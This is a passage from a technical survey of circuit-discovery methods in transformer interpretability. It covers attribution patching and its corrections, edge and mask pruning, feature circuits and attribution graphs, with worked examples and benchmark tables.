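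*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) uses Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, to show how much computation attribution patching saves. On a 1,024-token prompt, Chinchilla has about 2.7 billion neuron activations, and exact patching would need a separate forward pass for each.

### Scoring edges

Syed and colleagues applied the same formula to edges and called the result *edge attribution patching*, or EAP. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

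(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∇ᵥM,

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's outputs on the two prompts and ∇ᵥM is the gradient with respect to v's input. The input to v is a sum of earlier outputs, so changing any one term by some amount changes the whole input by the same amount. All edges into v therefore share a single gradient. In GPT-2 small, 157 output differences and 445 input gradients are enough to score all 32,491 edges.

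Syed and colleagues averaged the scores over many prompt pairs, ranked the edges by absolute score and kept the top k. They also checked the estimates against exact patching on the Docstring task. The R² between the two sets of scores was only 0.27, and EAP tended to overestimate effects by a factor of about two. The worst overestimates were for edges from the token and position encodings, where the score rose steeply and then leveled off as the activation moved toward its corrupted value.

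### An important component with a gradient of zero

Overestimates are easy to catch, because a researcher can patch the top-ranked components exactly and discard those that turn out to have little effect. An important component that is ranked too low is harder to find. Attribution patching can underestimate a component when a later part of the network is saturated, meaning that small changes in its input no longer affect its output.

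Suppose a component outputs x = 3 on the clean prompt and x′ = 0 on the corrupted one, and contributes 2 · min(x, 1) to the logit difference. Patching it lowers the contribution from 2 to 0, so the true effect is −2. But the function is flat above x = 1, so its gradient at x = 3 is 0. Attribution patching therefore estimates the effect as (0 − 3) × 0 = 0, the same as for a component that has no effect on the logit difference.

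Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this with *EAP-IG*, which borrows integrated gradients from work on input features. EAP-IG averages the gradients at m points along the path from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, instead of using only the gradient on the clean prompt. With m = 5, the points in the example are x = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3.0. The gradient is 2 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.4 and the new estimate is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. This is still too small in magnitude, but it is no longer zero.

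Li and Subramani instead start the sum at the corrupted prompt and stop one step before the clean one. The points are then 0, 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 and 2.4, the gradient is 2 at two of them, and the estimate is −2.4. Both versions approach −2 as m grows.

In a language model, the points on the path are blends of the two prompts' token embeddings, which the model processes like ordinary input. The method requires one forward and backward pass for each of the m steps. Hanna and colleagues tried between 2 and 50 steps on three tasks and found that three steps were enough. They used five to be safe, which made EAP-IG about five times slower than EAP. Averaging the gradients at the two ends of the path worked about as well on five of their six tasks.

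EAP-IG can also use KL divergence as the score. Plain EAP cannot, because the unpatched model is at the minimum of KL divergence, where every gradient is zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by taking gradients on the blended prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that researchers often judge the finished circuit by KL divergence too, so the search and the test then use the same measure.

On all six of Hanna and colleagues' tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's when both methods used the task's own score. The reason is that EAP-IG was better at identifying the top 50 or so edges, which matter most for a small circuit, not that its estimates were more accurate overall. Its errors were only slightly smaller on average, and its ranking of all edges agreed less well with exact patching than EAP's did. On IOI, with logit difference as the score, both methods'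 circuits leveled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits based on exact patching quickly passed 0.8.

### Saturated attention and canceling effects

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching wrongly ranks low and found two common causes. They call their corrected method AtP*.

One cause is saturation in attention. Softmax turns a head's query-key scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose one position's score is 6 points above that of the only alternative, so its weight is 0.998. If patching its key lowers its score by 8 points, its weight falls by 0.879, to 0.119. The gradient at the starting point predicts a fall of only 0.02, about 45 times too small.

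AtP* therefore recomputes the softmax exactly with each patched query or key and applies the linear approximation only from the attention weights onward. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes. In tests on Pythia-12B, it removed many of the worst omissions.

The other cause is cancellation. If a component raises the score by 1.00 directly and lowers it by 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. Overestimating the second part by 11% brings the estimated total to about zero. To prevent this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking a layer that carries part of the −0.90 leaves less to cancel the direct effect, so the estimate is no longer near zero. The extra backward passes add noticeably to the computation for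 a deep model. They also help less when researchers average over many prompts, because an exact cancellation on one prompt rarely recurs on the next.

Either correction can still miss important components. Kramár and colleagues therefore set aside the top-ranked components and patch random subsets of the rest. If effects are roughly additive, comparing the results for subsets with and without a given component gives a statistical upper bound on the largest missed effect.

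### Changing the rules of the backward pass

Another approach is to replace the gradient itself. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the difference a′ − a but multiply it by a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining image classifiers. The coefficients come from a modified backward pass:

- In layer normalization, the rescaling factor counts as a constant.
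- In attention, the weights count as constants.
- The activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1, and this factor counts as a constant.
- Where the network multiplies two signals together, each gets half the credit.

The GELU rule shows why this can help. GELU has its minimum near x = −0.75, where its gradient is almost zero and its output is −0.17. Patching x to 0 raises the output by 0.17, but the gradient estimate of this change is almost zero. The relevance rule instead uses Φ(−0.75) = 0.227 as the slope, which gives 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17. This matches the true change exactly, but only because the replacement value is zero.

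RelP needs the same three passes as attribution patching. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both methods with exact patching on 100 IOI prompt pairs in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. The gains were smaller for attention outputs. RelP also requires choosing rules for each type of model, while attribution patching uses gradients, which any trainable model has.

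Treating attention weights as constants assigns no importance to a component that matters only by changing where a head attends. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, still backpropagate through the attention weights but modify the gradient there. Their method, GIM, targets a problem they call *attention self-repair*. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we ablate the attention score of the first position, softmax moves all the weight to the second, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if we ablate both scores.

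The gradient behaves the same way. For the score at position j it is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ),

where sₖ is the weight on position k and gₖ is the effect of that weight on the model's output. If all positions with substantial weight are equally useful, every term is close to zero. Edin and colleagues found between 65 and 1,200 such cases per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

To fix this, they flatten the softmax during the backward pass. With attention scores of 4, 4 and 0, the third position normally has a weight of 0.9%. Halving the scores raises this to 6.3%, so the difference between useful and useless positions contributes more to the gradient. GIM also freezes the factor in layer normalization and halves the gradient at multiplications, as RelP does. Edin and colleagues explain the halving with an input X = 3 that determines both a query, 4X = 12, and a key, 5X = 15.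 Their product is 180, so setting X to zero lowers it by 180. The gradient is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the estimate is 3 × 120 = 360, which counts X twice.

Unlike AtP*, GIM tries to estimate the effect of changing several scores together. In the self-repair example, exact patching of a single score also shows no effect, so the gradient accurately estimates the wrong quantity. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM's estimate is right only if a patch affects all the scores it changes together, which their method assumes without checking. Dividing by two is also crude when a component influences the query much more than the key.

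### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, returned to the effect of patching one component and asked what the straight-line approximation leaves out. With δ = a′ − a, the error is

true effect − estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder,

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the activation. The remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where L limits how fast H changes along the path. Adding the Hessian term to the estimate therefore leaves only the remainder. In the query-key example, the score is 20X², the second derivative is 40 and δ is −3. The correction is ½ × 9 × 40 = 180, which changes the estimate from −360 to the true −180.

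The full matrix H would be very large, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. Backpropagating through the first backward pass gives this product. On GPT-2 small, this increased the time per prompt from 0.4 to 1.1 seconds.

The Hessian here covers everything between the component and the output. Zhang and Wang found that this curvature was between 2 and 66 times that of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. They take this as evidence that purely local corrections are not enough.

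For large patches, they divide the path from a to a′ into K steps and apply the correction at each, which reduces the bound on the remainder by a factor of K². In the saturated example, the function is flat at x = 3, so the second derivative is also zero and a single step corrects nothing. Five steps give an estimate of −1.2, the same as EAP-IG.

Zhang and Wang tested attention heads in five families of models, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They used IOI with swapped names, Greater-Than, and factual completions, and replaced one token at random in the last two tasks. The score was the log-probability of the correct token. The table gives the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The last column gives the error for a version of integrated gradients that moves one head at a time, with ten steps.

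| Task and model | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| IOI, Pythia-410M | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| IOI, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
| Greater-Than, GPT-2 small | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
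| Greater-Than, Pythia-410M | 35.7 | 25.6 | 21.5 | 24.6 |
| Greater-Than, Gemma-2-2B | 7.4 | 0.6 | – | – |
| Greater-Than, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 | – |
| Facts, Pythia-410M | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Facts, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Facts, Gemma-2-2B | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Facts, Llama-3.1-8B | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Facts, Gemma-2-9B | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

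One step reduced the error in every case except IOI on Pythia-410M, where the patches were so large that the correction overshot. With the same number of backward passes, the five-step version tied with integrated gradients in seven of nine comparisons and was more accurate in the other two. Zhang and Wang estimate that integrated gradients would take 25 GPU-days per task on Llama-3.1-8B, because it handles each of the 1,024 heads separately.

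The factual tasks improved much less. Both multi-step methods should converge on the exact effect as the number of steps grows. On these tasks, their results differ by only about half a point but are still wrong by 32% to 64%. Such a small difference suggests that the remaining error comes from something other than too few steps.

The paper's main text also reports that one step cuts the top-five error by 72–90% for attention heads. According to its appendix, these figures are medians over all heads, most of which already had small errors. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, the median error fell from 5.4% to 0.5%. The table gives a better picture of the error for heads that would make up a circuit.

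Zhang and Wang describe computing the corrections for all heads together in two backward passes. But if every head's shift enters the product at once, the result includes interactions between heads, which the formula for a single head leaves out. Excluding these interactions would take a separate product for each head.

They also propose a *reliability score*, the size of the Hessian term divided by the size of the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, a cutoff of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off. They suggest correcting only flagged components, and report that on IOI in GPT-2 small this captured 97% of the improvement with 28% of the compute. However, computing the score requires the Hessian term, and once that term is known, the one-step correction takes no extra compute. The score is more useful for deciding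 which components to correct with several steps or an exact patch.

Better estimates changed which heads ranked highest. Head 11 in layer 4, part of the IOI circuit, had the seventh-largest true effect, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, five steps increased the overlap with the true top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%, though the ranking of all heads hardly changed.

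Another option, which takes less compute, is to measure the errors directly. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026), a follow-up by Zhang, Wang and a colleague, found that four components in GPT-2 accounted for 80% of the error. The estimates for these components tended to be wrong in the same direction on new prompts, so a few exact patches can correct many later estimates.

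### From a ranked list to a circuit

To turn scores into a circuit, a researcher must choose how many edges to keep. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) uses binary search to look for the smallest number of EAP-IG edges that preserves 80% of the model's performance, up to 5% of all edges. This finds the best cutoff only if faithfulness keeps rising as edges are added, which cancellation can prevent. Even then, a smaller circuit that skips some high-ranking edges may exist, because the search only considers sets made of the top edges in one ranking.

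The top k edges may not connect the input to the output. Suppose the edge from head A to the output has a score of 2.0, and A gets its information through 40 edges with scores of 0.05 each. If we keep only edges with scores above 0.1, we keep the edge out of A but none of the edges into it. All of A's inputs are then corrupted, so A produces its corrupted output and the edge we kept carries no useful information.

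Hanna and colleagues saw this on a subject-verb agreement task. They prune each circuit by repeatedly removing components that have no incoming or no outgoing edges, and this removed EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges entirely. EAP had given a low score to an edge this task depends on, the one from the token embeddings to the first MLP layer. Its circuits were completely unfaithful until they reached 1,000 edges.

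Hanna and colleagues partly solve this by building the circuit backward. They start with the output alone and repeatedly add the highest-scoring edge that leads into a component already in the circuit. Every component then has a route to the output, but some may have no route from the input. Building forward from the input can instead leave components with no route to the output. They suspect that finding the optimal connected circuit is NP-hard.

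A connected circuit is not necessarily minimal either, because each score estimates the effect of changing one edge while the rest of the model stays intact. If two edges supply the same information, both can score near zero, and a top-k circuit may then omit both and fail, whereas ACDC would keep one. Two edges that cancel each other can both rank near the top. Ranking by signed scores would drop the harmful one, but Hanna and colleagues use absolute scores because components that work against the correct answer are part of the model's behavior.

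More accurate scores would not solve this. Zhang and Wang's method corrects for curvature one component at a time, while redundancy and cancellation depend on pairs and larger groups. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads and more than 500 million pairs of edges. Zhang and Wang state that their method does not address completeness or minimality. Hanna and colleagues' results also suggest that accuracy is not enough. On a task of naming the category a word belongs to, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges, while no circuit of up to that size built from exact patching scores was fully faithful.

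## Learning which connections to keep

ACDC keeps or removes edges one at a time, and attribution patching scores each edge while the rest of the model is intact. *Mask training* gives every edge a gate that can be open, closed or partly open, and sets all the gates together using gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. The model's own weights stay fixed.

### From a switch to a gate

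Gradient descent changes numbers a little at a time, so it can't directly learn a choice between keeping and removing an edge. Giving the edge a gate z between 0 and 1 makes that choice continuous. At z = 1 the edge carries its normal value, at z = 0 its ablated value, and in between a blend of the two.

A network full of half-open gates would not tell anyone which edges to keep, so most methods add noise that discourages them. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, write out the usual choice, the *hard concrete* gate. Each gate has a learnable number θ. At every training step, the method draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

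s = σ( (log u − log(1 − u) + θ) / 0.66 )

z = 1.2s − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1,

where the sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With θ = 0, the gate is fully closed 17% of the time, fully open 17% of the time and partly open otherwise. With θ = 4, it is fully open 92% of the time. Unpredictable gates make the output erratic, so training tends to push θ well above or well below zero.

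The noise also makes it possible to penalize size. The number of open gates changes in whole steps and has no useful gradient, but the probability that a gate is open changes smoothly with θ. The combined objective is

loss = KL(M‖C) + λ · Σ P(zₑ > 0),

averaged over prompts and noise, where M is the full model and C is the model with its gates in place. The sum is the expected number of edges kept, and λ is the price of each one.

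A single training step goes as follows:

1. Draw the noise and compute every gate.
2. Run the full model on the corrupted prompts and store the activations. Then run the gated model on the clean prompts, blending in the stored values wherever a gate is not fully open.
3. Compute the loss.
4. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradient for every gate.
5. Raise θ slightly for each edge where opening the gate would lower the KL divergence by more than the penalty would rise. Lower θ for the others.

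When KL divergence is the task score, an edge's EAP score is the negative of the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to that edge's gate. EAP computes this gradient once, in the intact model, whereas mask training recomputes it at every step in a partly pruned network.

The difference matters when two edges do the same job. Let a and b be the gates on two interchangeable edges, and suppose the KL divergence is 0.8(1 − a)(1 − b) and the penalty is 0.1(a + b). With both gates fully open, closing either one alone leaves the KL divergence unchanged, so the penalty starts to close both. When a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the gradient of the total loss is +0.02 for a and −0.06 for b, so training closes a further and reopens b. It ends with one edge, at a loss of 0.1, compared with 0.2 for keeping both and 0.8 for neither. If b had closed faster than a, training would have kept the edge gated by a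 instead.

Mask training can also remove two edges whose effects cancel, which ACDC would keep. If both gates close at the same rate, the output never changes and the penalty falls. Noise makes this harder because it often closes one gate before the other.

### Edge Pruning

Earlier researchers had trained masks over heads and other nodes, and in Conmy and colleagues' tests these methods did worse than ACDC. In June 2024, Adithya Bhaskar and colleagues at Princeton moved the gates to the edges, in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*. Component i receives

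Σⱼ [ zⱼᵢ yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ) ỹⱼ ],

summed over all earlier components j. Here zⱼᵢ is the gate on the edge from j to i, and yⱼ and ỹⱼ are j's outputs on the clean and corrupted prompts. Every component now sees its own blend, so the model can no longer keep one running sum in the residual stream. It has to store each earlier output separately, which takes much more memory.

Instead of fixing the price λ, the user chooses a target t for the share of edges to remove. If s is the current share, the penalty is

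λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)².

Gradient descent adjusts the gates to lower the loss, while gradient ascent adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ to raise it, so the pressure to shrink the circuit grows while the circuit is too large. The target rose from zero over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs usually settled slightly below the target, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it above 1, which no circuit can reach. They also gave each node a gate that switches off all its outgoing edges, because training with edge gates alone had trouble producing small circuits. After training, they rounded every gate to 0 or 1.

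They compared the method with ACDC and plain EAP on IOI sentences from 30 templates. All circuits in the table contain about 3.4% of GPT-2 small's edges. All runs used one Nvidia H100 GPU.

| Method | 200 examples: KL (time) | 400 examples: KL (time) | 100,000 examples: KL (time) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 (5.2 hours) | 0.88 (11.3 hours) | – |
| EAP | 3.47 (21 seconds) | 3.66 (43 seconds) | 3.78 (3.4 hours) |
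| Edge Pruning | 0.25 (46 minutes) | 0.22 (49 minutes) | 0.20 (51 minutes) |

For comparison, choosing between the two names at random gives a KL divergence of about 0.69. Edge Pruning's running time hardly changed because the number of training steps was fixed. The method had an advantage over EAP because it trained on KL divergence, which was also the test measure, but the circuits were tested on sentences not used in training. On a single-template version of IOI and a task of choosing "he" or "she", the three methods' results were much closer. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that estimating edges one at a time is good enough for such simple tasks. Edge Pruning also recovered the known circuits of two Tracr models perfectly.

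The largest test was on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta with 3.87 million edges. The model's task was to evaluate Boolean expressions such as "((not False) and False) or True". The test produced two circuits, one from prompts with an instruction and one from prompts with three worked examples.

| Prompt | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Full model's accuracy | Same answer as the model |
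|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 82.00% | 90.00% |
| Worked examples | 1,464 | 87.25% | 89.25% | 91.25% |

Both circuits are under 0.04% of the graph and nearly match the model's accuracy, but each gives a different answer from the model on about one prompt in ten. They share 653 edges, which suggests the model handles the two kinds of prompt in partly the same way. Each run took about 35 hours on 32 H100s. The circuits were still too large to interpret fully, and Bhaskar and colleagues explained only one small region, in which one head attends from "and" or "or" to the word before it, and a later head uses the result.

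Newer work has reduced the computing resources the method needs and extended it to other problems. Haider and colleagues put gates on nodes instead of edges, down to single neurons, which let them search Llama-3.1-8B on one 40-gigabyte GPU. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* uses attribution scores to narrow the search before training a mask. *SafeSeek* (2026) trains masks to find circuits behind a language model's safety behavior, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies the approach to speech models.

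### Circuits that have to work alone

The speech study uses DiscoGP, a method that Yu, Niu and colleagues first described in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), a month after Edge Pruning. They object to filling removed edges with activations from other prompts, so their circuits have to do the task with everything else set to zero. In the published version, *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2025), they call such a standalone circuit a *sheaf*. A sheaf can be a subset of the model's individual weights as well as its edges.

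DiscoGP uses a *Gumbel-sigmoid* gate, which is noisy in a similar way. The forward pass rounds each gate to 0 or 1, and the backward pass ignores the rounding, so the network under test is always a real subnetwork. The loss has three terms:

loss = −log p_C(ŷ) − λ_c · (1/K) Σₖ log p_R(yₖ) + λ_s · (expected share of weights and edges kept)

- The first term is small if the circuit C gives a high probability to ŷ, the full model's own answer.
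- The second is the completeness term. R is the rest of the model, with the circuit removed, and y₁ to y_K are the possible answers. The term is smallest when R gives them all the same probability.
- The third is the size penalty, summed over the share of weights and the share of edges.

On IOI, if R still gives Mary a probability of 0.97 and John 0.03, the completeness term is 1.77 before weighting. If R gives each 0.5, the term falls to its minimum of 0.69.

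This term penalizes a circuit like C₁ in Wang and colleagues' example, which leaves a second route to the answer working in R. But moving a single essential component of that route into the circuit is enough to make R fail, and the size penalty favors moving no more than that. The circuit may then contain a fragment of the second route that it does not need.

DiscoGP's IOI circuit kept 2.0% of the edges and 1.8% of the weights, and was right on 100% of prompts with everything else zeroed. The rest of the model was right on 49%, about as often as guessing. ACDC's circuit was right on 52% and EAP's on 58%. On six grammar tasks, DiscoGP scored between 95% and 99.7%, while Edge Pruning scored between 50% and 88%. Part of this gap comes from the test, because methods that search with patched activations don't select circuits for surviving zeroing. Yu and colleagues also report 51.6% for ACDC on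 IOI with mean ablation, but this is the same as its score with zeros, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

They argue for zeros on the grounds that patching removes too little. On IOI, the values that edges carried on clean and corrupted prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.597 for unrelated sentences. However, a corrupted prompt is supposed to change only the detail that the task depends on. A small change in direction could replace all the information about which name is correct, so high similarity does not show that this information survived.

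A circuit can also be accurate while its output differs greatly from the full model's. In Haider and colleagues' comparison on IOI, DiscoGP's circuit was right on 93% of prompts, but its KL divergence from the full model was 6.69, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning's circuit, and its average logit difference was 8.75, compared with 3.62. DiscoGP's first loss term keeps falling as the circuit gives the target answer more probability, even if the full model gives it less.

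### Seeds and settings

A mask depends on its random starting point. Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with 12 seeds on each of three tasks. The circuits were almost equal in size and faithfulness, but pairs typically overlapped with an IoU of only 0.5 to 0.7. Chen and colleagues found far lower overlap when they trained runs to avoid each other's edges.

The user also has to choose learning rates, penalty weights and the length of training. On the Tracr model that reverses a list, Bhaskar and colleagues found it easy to prune too much or too little until they doubled the usual number of steps. ACDC has essentially one setting, the threshold τ, although its results depend on the order in which it tests the edges.

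### Selecting a circuit or building one

A more serious objection is that training the mask may produce a subnetwork that does the task in a way the full model does not. Choosing which parts of a network to keep is a powerful form of learning. For example, earlier experiments found masks that made networks with random weights perform well on image tasks.

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a replication study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tests the objection on small two-layer language models. It uses the node-pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, but with zero ablation instead of mean ablation. In the clearest test, the researcher invented a nonsense task in which the circuit had to continue a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods" with "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. Training found a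 circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "she" or "he" needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense task was only a little harder.

Pruning had also changed the circuits for sensible tasks. In one model, a head attended strongly from the last word to the name, but in the pruned version it attended equally to every word. The circuit worked only because the remaining nodes were nearly inactive except on names. Another node responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit.

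A third test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". In the training sentences, the two names always had opposite genders, so a model could choose the right pronoun either by matching the first name's gender or by taking the opposite of the second's. The full model was right on 81% of sentences where both names had the same gender, so it cannot have relied on the second rule. Yet the pruned models from many of the 77 successful runs gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on those sentences. Adding same-gender sentences to the training set would have exposed the wrong rule, but researchers cannot anticipate every such ambiguity.

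Layer normalization may contribute, because pruning shrinks the activations and the final normalization scales them back up, so a few nodes that each slightly favor the right answer can have a large effect. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model led to much larger circuits. On the pronoun task with two names, it improved results on same-gender sentences in one model and worsened them in a smaller one.

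Haider and colleagues agree that zero or mean ablation can let pruning learn a new solution, so they ablate with corrupted activations instead. Corrupted activations push the model toward a specific wrong answer, so the circuit has to contain components that distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. This argument is plausible, and the replication study also suggests that zero ablation made the circuits less faithful. Repeating the nonsense task with corrupted activations would test the argument directly.

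Bhaskar and colleagues provide some evidence for Edge Pruning itself. They removed each of a circuit's edges from the circuit and, separately, from the full model, and measured the resulting KL divergence. On all four tasks, edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit, and the two effects were almost proportional. Some edges mattered slightly in the circuit and not at all in the model, possibly because the circuit lacks backup components that the model has. The test covers only edges that the circuit contains. The replication study checked the reverse, whether circuits contained the model's 20 or so most important nodes, and all the circuits did poorly. Many of the missing nodes seemed to supply something like a constant, though, so their absence may not mean that the circuit uses a different method from the model.

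A commenter on the study proposes changing the training instead. Ablating everything outside the circuit at once lets the search choose removals whose side effects happen to produce the right answer. The commenter would ablate only some of the discarded nodes, with an adversary choosing the combination that does the most damage. The circuit would then have to keep working whichever discarded nodes are restored. The adversary would have to use the same combination for a whole batch of prompts, because otherwise it could break even a good circuit by exploiting noise.

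The experiments show that the objection holds for node masks with zero ablation in small models, but not how often it applies to Edge Pruning. Better optimization alone would not remove the risk, because mask training optimizes a score directly, and Geng and colleagues point out that a search cannot correct a score that is higher for the wrong circuit. Bhaskar and colleagues themselves advise using the full model to check any conclusion drawn from a circuit.

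## Choosing the units: heads, neurons or learned features

How small a circuit looks depends on which units the search counts. Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit has 26 attention heads, but each head in GPT-2 small has about 197,000 weights, or about 5.1 million across the circuit. Labeling a head a name mover doesn't specify which of its weights move names and which serve unrelated behaviors.

Single neurons are a finer unit, but many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons and reuses each neuron for many concepts. If so, a simple mechanism could involve many neurons, and a few heads could contain a complicated one.

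### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations in terms of *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. For an activation vector x, it gives

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a fixed direction, fᵢ is the strength of feature i on the current input, and b is a constant. The error term ε is what the features don't reconstruct. Training penalizes both the size of the error and the total strength of the features, so most features are inactive on any one input.

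A *transcoder* is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from the layer's input instead of describing the model's state at one point. Because it approximates the layer's computation, a transcoder makes it easier to trace how one feature affects another across the layer.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, introduced the approach that later work on feature circuits builds on. They studied subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, using pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". Their method has four steps:

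1. Attach an SAE to the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of each layer, and replace each activation with its features plus the error term. The two add up to the original activation, so the model's output doesn't change.
2. Estimate the effect of patching each feature and each error term, using gradients averaged over ten points.
3. Keep every node whose estimated effect exceeds a threshold, and filter the edges in the same way.
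4. Mean-ablate all the other nodes and measure faithfulness on new sentences.

The last step left the earliest layers intact because features there tend to respond to specific words, and the new sentences contained different words.

Fewer than 100 nodes of a feature circuit accounted for most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. Ablating a few nodes of a feature circuit also destroyed the behavior, whereas hundreds of neurons had to be ablated for the same effect.

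The comparison is not entirely fair, because the feature circuits could include error terms. An error term counts as one node, but in Pythia-70M it is a vector of 512 numbers, and nobody knows what those numbers represent. Suppose a circuit of 80 features and five error terms is faithful. We can conclude that the 80 features are sufficient only if the circuit still works after we ablate the five error terms. Otherwise, we know only that the features and error terms are sufficient together.

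Marks and colleagues ran this check. The errors accounted for only 1–15% of the variance in the activations, but removing the residual stream errors severely disrupted the model and limited how faithful any circuit could be. Removing the attention and MLP errors did less harm. Some of the harm may have been general damage to the model rather than lost information about singular and plural, but either way the features alone were not sufficient. The errors alone were also insufficient, since ablating a few features destroyed the behavior even with every error term in place.

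A circuit small enough to understand may explain little of the model's behavior. For a case study of sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained. They could describe how this circuit works: some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and others carry this information past the end of the clause. However, the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

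### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced a model's computation on one prompt at a time. They used *cross-layer transcoders*. A feature in such a transcoder takes its input from the residual stream at a single layer, but it helps to predict the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They substituted these features for all the MLP layers to build a *replacement model*. With 10 million features, the replacement model for an 18-layer transformer predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and prompts that were easy for it.

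To study a particular prompt, they closed the remaining gap with a *local replacement model*, which adds back the transcoder's errors as constants and freezes the attention patterns and normalization factors at their original values. The output then matches the original model's exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out that this holds only for that prompt, because the error terms are specific to it. The match isn't evidence that the features are sufficient, since a transcoder with no features would match just as well. Its error terms would contain the entire MLP output.

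With these parts frozen, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from tokens, earlier features and error terms. The *attribution graph* draws each contribution as an edge. It can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it by influence:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix A.
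2. Multiply the edges along each path to get the path's strength. Add up the strengths of all paths from a node to the output to get the node's influence. The matrix A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I gives these sums for all pairs of nodes at once.
3. Keep the most influential nodes until they account for 80% of the total influence. Then keep the strongest remaining edges, up to 98%.

This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

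Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph covers. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines the *replacement score* as the fraction of paths from the input tokens to the output that run entirely through features. The *completeness score* is the fraction of each node's input that comes from features or tokens rather than errors, weighted by the node's influence. This score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion.

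For example, suppose the output gets 75% of its input from feature F and 25% from an error term, and F gets half its input from a token and half from another error term. The only path without an error has a strength of 0.75 × 0.5, so the replacement score is 0.375. For completeness, the output has a weight of 1 and F has a weight of 0.75, which gives

(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.5) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.64.

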